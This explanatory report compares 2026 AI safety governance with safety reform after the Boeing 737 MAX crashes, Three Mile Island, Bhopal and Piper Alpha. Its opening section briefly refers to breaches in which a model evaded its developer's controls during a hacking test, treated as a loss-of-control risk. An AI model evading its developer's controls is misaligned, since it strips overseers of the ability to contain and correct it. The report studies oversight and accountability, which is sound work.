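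Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Donald Trump on 29 September in an attempt to set common commitments. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and has no legal force, but NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

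The accord had some visible effect, since OpenAI cited it when announcing the four assessors. ITPro took this as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act, while Mowshowitz thought nobody had forced it. He was more troubled that OpenAI cited the accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. The accord calls for independent assessment of safety controls, which OpenAI can plausibly claim to have arranged, whereas Altman had promised access like an employee's. A modest common standard can thus make it easier for a company to retreat from its own stronger promise.

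Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Around the start of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers prove their safeguards are adequate whenever a model is about to cross a set level of capability. Such a rule would apply before any incident. They did not specify who would enforce it.

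The proposed measure of capability, perplexity, also has problems. It reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely continuations, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published values, because they come from internal code. A developer could therefore be the only one able to tell whether its model had reached the level at which proof is required.

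### Reporting duties that already existed

California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI predate the breaches, so neither was a response to them. OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company planned to comply with both. It commits OpenAI to investigating the root cause of incidents and reporting those that qualify to the authorities by the legal deadlines.

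Whether the Hugging Face breach qualified is debatable. The framework counts a model that evades its developer's controls as a loss-of-control risk, which describes the breach. But it focuses on severe harm, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, and the breach caused far less. It also applies mainly to models that OpenAI has released, and covers some internal uses only where a model might evade oversight. Only one of the two models involved was on sale.

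The framework also describes a response plan, with procedures for employees to raise concerns, for judging severity and notifying the right teams. OpenAI therefore had an escalation procedure on paper, as the law required, before 27 June, when its on-call staff advised that the hacking test could continue. The procedure evidently did not work under pressure, and in August OpenAI promised to define which warnings staff must escalate.

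Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, searched reports of 480 incidents from the AI Incident Database for keywords indicating compliance with the EU's AI Act and data protection law and with a voluntary American framework. In 77.1% of cases, they found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires for high-risk systems on the market. Among incidents where the duty to report a serious incident applied, they found no sign of a report in 82.9%.

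These figures don't measure how often companies broke the law, because the incidents go back to 2020 and the AI Act dates from June 2024. News stories may also omit reports that companies did file, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge. The keywords can also overcount. They suggest that someone recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of incidents, whereas Xiao and colleagues found a removal, recall or discontinuation in at most 16% of theirs. The samples differ, but probably not by enough to explain that gap.

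In the study, 87.5% of the 24 incidents that companies detected through their own monitoring showed at least partial compliance with the monitoring duty, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders found. The researchers caution that companies with good monitoring may be better run in general. A more basic problem is that they used the method of detection as part of their evidence of monitoring, so an incident that a company detected itself was likely to count as compliant almost by definition.

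A better test would start with incidents that happen after the duties take effect, and ask regulators which ones they had heard about and when. It would also need to include failures during training and testing. The study covers only deployed systems, so its method would have missed the breaches that prompted most of the 2026 audits and standards.

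## Boeing: the response between the two 737 MAX crashes

Aviation has long had many of the safeguards that AI developers began to adopt in 2026, including written hazard assessments, outside approval of each design and investigators with legal powers. Even so, the same software caused two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners to crash within five months. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Between the crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) quantified the danger and let the aircraft keep flying.

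### What MCAS did

Boeing built the MAX to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The new engines were too large to fit under the old 737's wings, so Boeing mounted them higher and further forward. This changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Engine thrust could then push the nose even higher, towards a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

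Boeing's remedy was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor indicated a high angle of attack, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, for up to 10 seconds at a time to push the nose down. Pilots could stop it with a switch, but it could start again five seconds after they released it, and would keep repeating until they cut power to the stabiliser's motor.

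MCAS relied on a single sensor. If that sensor wrongly reported a high angle, the software pushed a normally flying aircraft towards the ground. MCAS activated more than 20 times on Lion Air 610, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

Boeing originally designed the system for high-speed turns, then gave it more power in 2016 so that it would also work at low speeds. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, describes this as a change from a "relatively benign" system to a "much more aggressive" one.

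### A hazard assessment that fell behind the design

Boeing assessed what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond and found the result "catastrophic". Boeing still assumed that airline pilots would respond successfully within four seconds, as FAA guidance suggested. The NTSB later criticised Boeing for not accounting for the many alarms that a failed sensor would set off at once.

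The pilots were the only backup for the single sensor, so safety depended on them reacting within four seconds. A false activation was a nuisance if they reacted in time, but could destroy the aircraft if they took 10 seconds. Boeing noted the simulator result in at least six internal documents, but could find no record of having told the FAA.

In June 2016 an employee asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague wrongly assured him that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another employee asked whether repeated activations were a safety problem and was told they weren't, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. The simulator result is better evidence than these emails, which are easy to pick out of 600,000 pages of records after a crash. Boeing had tested the failure and written down how severe it was, which puts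 the hazard in the clearest grade of foreseeability.

In a presentation to the FAA on 17 December 2018, Boeing explained why it had not redone the assessment. It had finished its failure analysis before the 2016 redesign and judged that the redesign didn't require another. It had identified false data from one sensor as a possible failure but had relied on engineering judgement instead of analysing it. It had also treated repeated MCAS activations as no worse than a single one, and had never updated its hazard table to describe the stronger version of MCAS.

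Boeing also had a commercial motive. As early as 2013, it tried to avoid classifying MCAS as a new function, because that would have meant higher costs, closer scrutiny and more pilot training. On 30 March 2016, hours after senior managers approved the stronger version, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. A fresh hazard assessment might have made both decisions harder to defend, but this doesn't show that anyone skipped the assessment for that reason.

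The FAA was poorly placed to notice. It had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, and 39% of respondents to a 2016 company survey said they had experienced undue pressure. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reported that the international panel found the FAA didn't know enough about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it. The rules for modified aircraft also let manufacturers assess their changes without analysing how every part of the plane would interact.

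After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA, in a draft review, both concluded that none of this had broken the rules, and they may well have been right. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that a complex aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe, and recommended designing out hazards instead of relying on pilots to deal with them.

### Instructions first, software later

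Boeing sent airlines a bulletin eight days after the Lion Air crash, and the FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November. Boeing and the FAA told pilots to treat a false MCAS activation as a runaway stabiliser, an emergency with an existing checklist, but did not mention MCAS by name in either document.

The FAA had deleted the name MCAS from its draft. It later explained that an unfamiliar term could confuse crews in an emergency, when they needed to act rather than work out the cause. This concern has some merit, but Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told Congress that the signs of an MCAS failure differed significantly from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser. Pilots who didn't know what the software did would therefore take longer to see that the runaway stabiliser checklist applied. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked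 for more information.

These instructions were a weak corrective action because the software could still push the nose down after one sensor failed. They were also meant to be temporary. On 27 November Boeing officials told the pilots' union at American Airlines that a software fix might take "six weeks-ish". The FAA expected the fix by July 2019.

### What the FAA's estimate implied

On 3 December 2018 the FAA completed a risk analysis of the MAX. The agency estimated that if Boeing didn't fix MCAS, the fleet would have 15.4 fatal accidents over its lifetime, even with the new instructions. The FAA assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft and that only one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly.

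The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure gives the lifetime as 30 years, while Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives about 45. Both could be right if 30 years is the life of one aircraft and 45 is the time from the fleet's first delivery to its last retirement.

The committee divided 15 crashes by 30 years and got one every two years, which would mean about a 26% chance of a crash in the seven months until July 2019. The FAA's prediction implied a lower chance for those months, because most of the 4,800 aircraft had not been built yet. The fleet had 387 aircraft at the time of the second crash, and would have averaged about 400 between December and July if deliveries had continued at the same pace.

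If 4,800 aircraft each fly for 30 years, they accumulate 144,000 aircraft-years, so 15.4 accidents means one per 9,350. Four hundred aircraft flying for seven months accumulate about 233. The expected number of crashes before the fix was therefore about 0.025, or a chance of one in 40. (Spreading the same accidents over 45 years for each aircraft lowers it to one in 60.)

That is much less alarming than one crash every two years, and it may help explain why the FAA let the aircraft fly. But the result's reliability depends on the assumption about crews. The table shows how the result changes if more crews fail and everything else stays the same.

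| Crews who fail to respond properly | Fatal accidents over the fleet's life | Chance of at least one before July 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 15 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 10 | About 150 | 22% |
| 1 in 2 | About 770 | 71% |

There was already reason to doubt the first row. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reported that the FAA expected 99 crews in 100 to react correctly within 10 seconds, but Boeing's test pilot had needed longer. The FAA apparently hadn't seen that result, but it knew that a different Lion Air crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft the day before the crash and had landed safely. So one of the two crews known to have faced the fault had failed. If the true failure rate were one in 100, the chance of a failure in two attempts would be only about 2%.

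Two flights are a tiny sample, and neither crew had received the new instructions. People also studied the earlier flight only because of the crash, which biases the sample towards failure. Still, the FAA needed strong evidence that the instructions would reduce failures to one in 100, and a list of symptoms with an existing checklist did not provide it.

### Why the aircraft kept flying

Boeing maintained at the November meeting that MCAS did not depend on a single point of failure, because the trained pilot was part of the system. In a 30 January 2019 letter to the FAA about training, Boeing wrote that the differences MCAS made did not affect flight safety. It proposed that pilots learn about the system from written material.

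The FAA's head of aviation safety, Ali Bahrami, held the same view of pilots. He and colleagues briefed two members of Congress on 14 February and described the Lion Air crash as a "one-off". He later said the FAA had always regarded the instructions as an interim measure and the redesign as the real solution.

The FAA gave other reasons only after the second crash, so they are weaker evidence of its earlier thinking. Its administrator, Stephen Dickson, testified in December 2019 that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash. He contradicted this in his written answers, where he said the FAA knew that a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down. An FAA representative said in the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’* that an unsafe condition had been obvious from the start, and that analyses of this kind often overstate the danger. This analysis may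 have overstated some inputs, such as how often sensors fail, but its assumption about crews was optimistic.

The case for keeping the MAX flying after the first crash was stronger than it looks now. Boeing was already working on a software fix, pilots had a procedure that could stop MCAS, and by the FAA's estimate a second crash before the fix was unlikely. But the design, the pilot instructions and the FAA's estimate all assumed that pilots would react correctly, so none of them protected against that assumption being wrong. Boeing also delivered nearly 150 more MAX aircraft between the crashes. The FAA could have stopped deliveries until the fix was ready, which would have limited the risk without grounding aircraft already in service.

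A panel of the National Academies of Sciences reviewed the FAA's method in 2022 and made 13 recommendations. The FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 estimate with the panel, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

### The second crash and the redesign

Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, again after a sensor failure triggered MCAS. Ethiopian investigators reported that the crew had cut power to the stabiliser, as the instructions required, but could not move it back by hand and switched the power on again. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more. The crew had also left the engines at high thrust, and the resulting speed made the stabiliser harder to move, so remembering to cut the power was evidently not enough.

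China, Britain, Australia and several other countries grounded the MAX within two days, until someone could show it was safe. The FAA did not ground it until 13 March, arguing that it had no data to justify doing so. It changed its mind after Boeing showed it that the two flights had followed similar paths, and that a part from the wreckage indicated the flaps were up, as they must be for MCAS to operate.

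The FAA (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's control over the stabiliser among the safety issues in its review of the redesign. The new software compares two sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. This is a strong corrective action, since a false reading from one sensor can no longer start the sequence. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator, which Boeing had tried to avoid from the start. It lifted the grounding in November 2020, almost two years after Boeing had predicted that a fix would take about six weeks.

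Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the following month. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail. Under this rule, Boeing would have had to disclose the concerns about MCAS that it kept to itself. The act also required the FAA to mandate safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding hazards, judging their risk and checking whether the controls work. These systems are meant to ensure that companies continue to assess hazards after a design changes.

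### The door plug and the factory

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. Nobody died. The NTSB found that four bolts meant to hold the plug in place were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, had opened the plug for a repair without recording it, so nobody checked afterwards that it was secure.

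Missing bolts are a different hazard from faulty software, and the accident is not evidence that the MCAS repair failed. But Boeing had received warnings about the Renton factory before either crash. In the summer of 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior manager there, urged his superiors to pause production. In later letters to the board, he cited schedule pressure, overworked employees and departures from procedure. Dennis Muilenburg, then chief executive, told Congress that Boeing had not slowed production in response. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that these problems had contributed to the MAX crashes, which may be why Boeing's response, which focused on design, left them largely in place.

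Pierson's warning was too general to predict a missing bolt. In its final conclusions, in June 2025, the NTSB blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory workers, and the FAA for failing to make the company correct repeated problems with how workers removed and recorded parts. It also found fault with Boeing's safety management system, which the company had adopted voluntarily. The FAA did not issue its rule requiring manufacturers to have such systems until April 2024, more than three years after the law passed and three months after the accident.

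In February 2024, an expert panel created by the 2020 law reported that Boeing's senior managers and other staff viewed the company's safety culture differently. The panel had begun work before the door plug came off, so hindsight affected its finding less than it affected the later reviews. The FAA then gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan for improving quality. That June, the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation asked the FAA's administrator how he would make sure Boeing carried out the plan.

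In 2024 the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. Boeing had kept increasing production after the Lion Air crash, and cut it from 52 a month to 42 only after the second crash, when it could no longer deliver the planes. The FAA's cap addressed schedule pressure more directly because Boeing could not lift it to meet a sales target. The FAA raised the cap to 42 in October 2025.

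## Nuclear power, chemicals and offshore oil: standards written after disasters

After disasters in nuclear power, chemicals and offshore oil, new standards covered whole industries, including companies that had never had a serious accident, whereas the FAA's production cap applied only to Boeing. American nuclear operators set up a shared inspection body, American chemical companies adopted a common code, and Britain required offshore operators to show in advance that their platforms were safe enough to run. These standards are decades old, unlike the White House accord and the AI safety cases of 2026, so researchers have had time to measure some of their effects.

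### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The accident released some radiation and cost billions of dollars. It also alarmed the owners of every other American reactor, since another accident anywhere could turn the public and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) against all of them. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's book and the first in-depth account of the industry's reform, takes its title from this shared risk. By the end of 1980, every US utility that was running or building a nuclear plant had joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry had founded to police itself.

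INPO inspects its members' plants, accredits their training programmes, helps with equipment that keeps failing and tells every plant about failures at the others. Training grew especially fast. American utilities had 12 full-scale control room simulators in 1979 and 71 by 1988.

INPO keeps its evaluations confidential so that plant staff will speak freely. But chief executives learn how each other's plants scored, and an executive whose plant scores badly has to face colleagues who would suffer if it had an accident. The industry's mutual insurer also takes INPO's ratings into account. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000), mainly a study of the chemical industry, notes that INPO had twice shared an assessment with the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. It also cites Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO could rely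 on persuasion partly because its members knew the NRC might step in if persuasion failed.

Rees considers INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. Serious reactor accidents are too rare to confirm this directly, so David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell studied unplanned outages instead in *Learning by Accident?* (1996). More than 70% of these began with a scram, the rapid insertion of control rods to stop the nuclear reaction. A scram at high power puts great strain on the equipment and is another occasion on which a safety system could fail.

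The study covers 47 plants that were in commercial operation before 1976, and 5,349 periods of continuous running between then and the end of 1991. A simple count of outages per year would mislead, because plants spent more time shut down after the accident and so had fewer days on which anything could go wrong. The researchers instead estimated the risk that a running reactor would shut down unexpectedly, using a model of this form:

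risk on day *t* = *b*(*t*) × exp(*a* + *cx*)

Here *b*(*t*) is a baseline that depends on how long the reactor has been running, and *a* is a number specific to each plant in each period. The term *cx* covers other influences, such as the time since the last refuelling. If two plants differ only in *a*, the ratio of their risks is the same every day, so the researchers could compare plants and periods without knowing the shape of the baseline.

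Compared with 1976 to 1979, the average risk was 20% lower in 1980 to 1985 and 49% lower in 1986 to 1991. The 95% confidence interval for the 49% reduction is 44% to 54%, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

### INPO's share of the credit

It is much harder to tell how much of this improvement came from INPO. Every operator joined at about the same time, so there are no non-members to compare with. The NRC also ordered changes to control rooms and training, inspected plants more often, and in the late 1980s kept several plants closed for years because it considered them unsafe. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as a natural experiment in regulation because it led to a sudden and permanent tightening of the rules. Stricter rules helped lengthen the average refuelling outage from 8 weeks to more than 14. Maintenance during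 refuelling makes later breakdowns less likely, so regulation might have reduced unplanned outages even without INPO. The NRC and the industry also ran parallel programmes for sharing lessons between plants, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power*.

Experience could be another explanation, since operators get better at running a plant as it ages. But gains from experience usually slow after the first decade, and David and colleagues found that improvement sped up when most of the plants they studied were entering their second. This fits reforms that took years to complete, whether INPO or the NRC was responsible for the improvement.

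The researchers also found that the riskiest plants improved most. Of the 15 with the highest initial risk, 12 improved significantly, compared with three of the 15 with the lowest. The researchers suggest that INPO and the NRC concentrated on the riskiest plants. The contrast partly reflects how they measured improvement, because a plant that seldom shuts down has few outages left to prevent. In proportional terms, their estimates imply that risk fell by nearly 60% at the riskiest plants and by about 40% at the least risky. Luck may explain some of the remaining gap, since a plant with an unusually bad first period will tend to do better afterwards, but it can't explain why the average risk across all the plants halved.

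A plant with few outages can also have a serious hazard. Before the accident, the other reactor at Three Mile Island had the lowest outage risk of all 47 plants, yet it had the same valve flaw that played a major role in the meltdown. The study is good evidence that American reactors ran more reliably after 1979, but it doesn't show that a meltdown became half as likely.

### Responsible Care after Bhopal

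In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. During the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, later renamed the American Chemistry Council, imposed environmental codes on its members through a programme called Responsible Care. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed such codes only in industries that people distrust or consider inherently unsafe.

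Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices in areas such as pollution, process safety and emergency planning. But each company set its own targets and graded its own progress, and the association did not require outside checks. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". When King and Lenox wrote their study, the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

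*Policing Pollution* (Cunningham 1994), a report for Australia's Criminology Research Council, identified collective action problems in the programme early on. When the industry's reputation improves, every company benefits, including those that spent nothing on improving it. A company with a poor record can also join just for appearances.

King and Lenox tested whether members cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used emissions that about 3,600 plants reported to the government between 1987 and 1996, and weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each plant's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of product.

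Members started out dirtier than non-members and, in the simpler of two analyses, improved more slowly. The other analysis compared each company with itself over time, which removes any permanent differences between companies, and found no significant effect. But it could detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period, and there were few of those. Neither analysis gave any sign that membership helped. (The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise a large improvement.)

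### Selection into membership

Comparisons like these can be misleading because companies chose whether to join. The programme would look less effective than it was if companies joined because they were struggling to cut pollution and wanted help, and more effective if they were going to cut pollution anyway and wanted the credit.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for influences that made a company more likely to join but had no direct effect on the plant under study. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical facing local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow has to pay for that cleanup anyway, so joining costs it less, and when it joins, all its other plants become members too. The pressure in New Jersey doesn't directly push a Dow plant in Louisiana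 to pollute less. If plants like the one in Louisiana improved faster than non-members, the programme would probably be the cause.

Membership in the programme raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it, across 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Average pollution was falling by 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing about four years of progress.

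The method fails if a company such as Dow uses what it learns at a plant in New Jersey to reduce pollution at one in Louisiana. But that would make members look cleaner, so it can't explain the finding that they polluted more. The size of the increase is less certain, because the earlier draft, based on fewer plants, found no average change in pollution per employee, and found increases of 7% to 9% in only some versions of the analysis. The evidence that the programme did not reduce pollution is fairly strong, but the evidence that it made pollution worse is much weaker.

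### Fewer accidents, by an uncertain amount

The same researchers reached a very different result for accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 such accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%.

The 69% reduction depends heavily on the correction for selection. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides on the study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that members' plants had more accidents than non-members', at 1.59 per 100 plants a year against 1.12. The model arrives at a reduction by estimating that members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 without the programme, nearly four times the rate at other plants. Members' plants may well have been more dangerous to begin with,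 but that is a large difference to infer from about 126 accidents at those plants. The underlying effect was also significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than most studies use.

Another of the study's results raises doubts about the model. The researchers separately analysed the 212 of the 304 accidents that involved process safety or broke rules related to the code. For this smaller group, the model implies that members would have had 6.70 accidents per 100 plants without the programme, which is impossible if they would have had only 4.31 accidents of all kinds per 100 plants. Either the estimates are too imprecise to show the size of the effect, or the model is wrong in some other way.

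A different method, which matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, gave an estimated reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. If members would otherwise have had about 2.25 per 100, that is a fall of roughly 30%. This estimate seems more plausible than the 69% figure, although matching corrects only for differences researchers could measure. The 69% figure deserves little confidence, but Responsible Care may still have prevented a useful number of accidents.

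### Certification by outsiders

The association later tightened the programme. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes it telling critics that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system. From 2005 every member also had to be certified by an independent third party. King wrote in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his work with Lenox had directly helped the programme achieve its promise.

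The evidence on accidents is less encouraging. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, by Li, Khanna and Vidovic, compares accidents at members' and non-members' plants before and after the change, using data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. On average, accidents did not fall significantly more at members' plants, so the study doesn't show that certification reduced them.

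The study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Its 10,315 observations would include only about 130 accidents if accidents were as common as in Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data. A certifier may also confirm that a company has a management system without finding out whether the system makes its plants safer.

### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 explosions and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the British part of the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. Until then, the rules had largely specified what equipment a platform must have. Cullen recommended requiring each operator to work out how its own platform could cause a disaster and to argue that its precautions were good enough. Regulations made in 1992 turned this analysis and argument, called a safety case, into a legal duty,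 with HSE as the regulator.

The operator must show in a safety case that it has reduced the risk of a major accident as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE's specialists examine the safety case, and the platform cannot lawfully operate until they accept it. If the operator later makes a major change to the platform, it must revise the safety case. Boeing skipped the equivalent step when it gave MCAS more power.

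Britain responded to the Piper Alpha disaster by requiring operators to search for hazards on every platform. A rule against only the mistakes made there would have let operators overlook other hazards.

British waters have had no comparable platform disaster since 1988, but this is weak evidence that safety cases work. If such disasters would otherwise happen once every 20 years on average, there would still be a 15% chance of having none in 38 years. Oil and gas leaks, which can cause explosions, are frequent enough to show a trend. The more serious reported leaks became considerably rarer after the late 1990s.

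Safety cases may have contributed, but HSE began recording releases systematically only in 1992, just as the new system was starting, so there is no good baseline. The duty also applied to every platform, so there are no platforms without a safety case to compare against. North Sea production has declined since about 2000, which could reduce leaks, while ageing equipment could increase them. HSE also depends on operators to report their own leaks.

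Critics worry that safety cases become paperwork. An operator can hire consultants to write a long document that satisfies the regulator but that nobody on the platform uses. The best-known example comes from military aviation. In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave's official review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod over Afghanistan found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, and had missed the fire hazard that destroyed it. A regulator can reduce this danger by sending inspectors to check whether a platform matches its safety case, but the inspectors need to know enough to notice when it doesn't.

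The United States did not adopt the British system. In 2010 a blowout on a rig drilling for BP caused the largest oil spill in the history of the Gulf of Mexico. In a survey some weeks earlier, 46% of participating crew members felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. According to Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, the national commission on the spill recommended that the drilling industry regulate itself on the model of Responsible Care, although no study had then shown that Responsible Care reduced accidents.

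### Features that went with better results

| | INPO | Responsible Care before certification | Offshore safety cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks a company | INPO's expert inspectors, as well as the NRC | The company itself | HSE's specialists |
| What a company risks by falling short | Pressure from other chief executives, action by its insurer, closure by the NRC | Pressure from other chief executives | HSE can refuse to let the platform operate |
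| Why companies care about each other's safety | One accident could threaten every reactor | They share a bad reputation | The scheme depends little on this |
| Measured result | Outage risk halved, while regulation also tightened | No reduction in pollution, probably fewer accidents | Fewer serious leaks reported, with no earlier baseline |

Chief executives put pressure on laggards in both American programmes, so peer pressure alone probably doesn't explain INPO's better record. INPO's executives knew what inspectors had found at each plant. The chemical executives had to rely largely on companies' reports about themselves, which made it hard to shame a company that had rated itself too generously.

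King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company and gain nothing from protecting it. Adding outside checks to Responsible Care had no detectable effect on accidents. That result loosely fits their idea, since checks may do little unless a bad result has consequences, but the study may also have been too small to detect an effect.

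Companies' financial interests offer another explanation. At the 27 nuclear plants that improved significantly, operators lost 125 fewer days a year to unplanned outages, which David and colleagues valued at $48 million a year in replacement power. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran make a similar argument about chemicals. Preventing accidents reduces a company's liability and insurance costs and often requires little more than managers' attention, whereas cutting pollution requires new equipment and may earn the company nothing, especially when the pollutant is legal. A voluntary programme may therefore work fairly well where it draws managers' attention to losses they already want to avoid, but it will need sanctions where safety costs a company more than it saves.

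Three industries are too few to separate these explanations, because INPO had expert inspection, sanctions, a shared fate and a strong regulator all at once. It also had advantages that would be hard to copy. King and Lenox point out that it had fewer members than Responsible Care and that regulation limited competition among electric utilities, so one could help another run its reactors better without strengthening a rival.

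## Recalls, rocket launches and hospitals: whether organisations improve after failures

The histories of nuclear power, chemicals and offshore oil each involve many changes at once. Other researchers have collected the records of hundreds or thousands of organisations and measured how each performed after a failure. Large samples help, but they don't prevent a statistical error that affects many before-and-after comparisons.

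### Why a better year usually follows a bad one

If 1,000 identical factories average two accidents a year each, entirely at random, about 53 of them will have five or more in any given year. Those 53 will average 5.4 accidents that year and two the next, a fall of 63%, even if nobody does anything. If they all retrain their staff after the bad year, the retraining will seem to have prevented nearly two-thirds of their accidents.

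Regression to the mean distorts any comparison that begins with an unusually bad period, which is when organisations, including AI developers, tend to announce reforms.

A comparison group solves the problem. If only half of the 53 factories retrained their staff, both halves would fall back to two accidents, so nobody would credit the retraining. Records from several earlier years also help, because they show each factory's usual accident rate.

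### Coal mines after a death

Madsen's *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain* (2009) studied 20,864 American coal mines and 938 fatal accidents between 1983 and 2006, according to BYU News' *On 2-year-anniversary of disaster, BYU study on mine safety finds Crandall Canyon*. After a fatal accident, the chance of another at the same mine was about 85% lower for two years. The benefit then faded, and after about five years the mine was as dangerous as before.

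Regression to the mean doesn't easily explain why risk at these mines fell well below its usual level and then climbed back, since a mine that had merely been unlucky would return to its usual risk and stay there. But a mine may close for a while or produce less coal after a death, leaving fewer people underground to have accidents. Some of the 85% could therefore reflect lost working time unless the analysis fully allows for hours worked.

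The estimate also depends on few events. An average mine has a fatal accident once every 250 years. At that rate, 938 accidents would be followed by only seven or eight more at the same mines within two years, or about one after an 85% reduction. Large or dangerous mines must have had more repeats, but probably too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely.

Madsen also found that a fatal accident lowered the risk at other American mines by 2.5% to 3%. The country had about 39 fatal coal mining accidents a year, so a 2.5% reduction would prevent about one a year. Reducing the risk at one average mine by 85% for two years would prevent less than a hundredth of an accident. If both estimates are right, nearly all the benefit goes to mines that did not have the accident. The effect on other mines grew stronger after three or four years, probably because regulators had tightened the rules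 by then. But this effect is easier to doubt than the 85% reduction, since any general improvement in mining over those 24 years could look like learning from other mines' accidents.

Madsen's data could not show why the mines improved or relapsed. He suspected that lessons were lost when workers left, because 37% of mining employees leave their jobs each year. At that rate, if everyone were equally likely to leave, only about 10% of the people employed at the time of an accident would still be there five years later.

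### Drug companies and fading attention

Attention to safety can fade even when the staff stay. In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler argue that companies alternate between focusing on safety and focusing on other goals, such as efficiency or innovation. A serious error shifts their attention to safety, but as its effect weakens, they return to the other goals and new errors follow. The researchers developed this theory from NASA's loss of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003.

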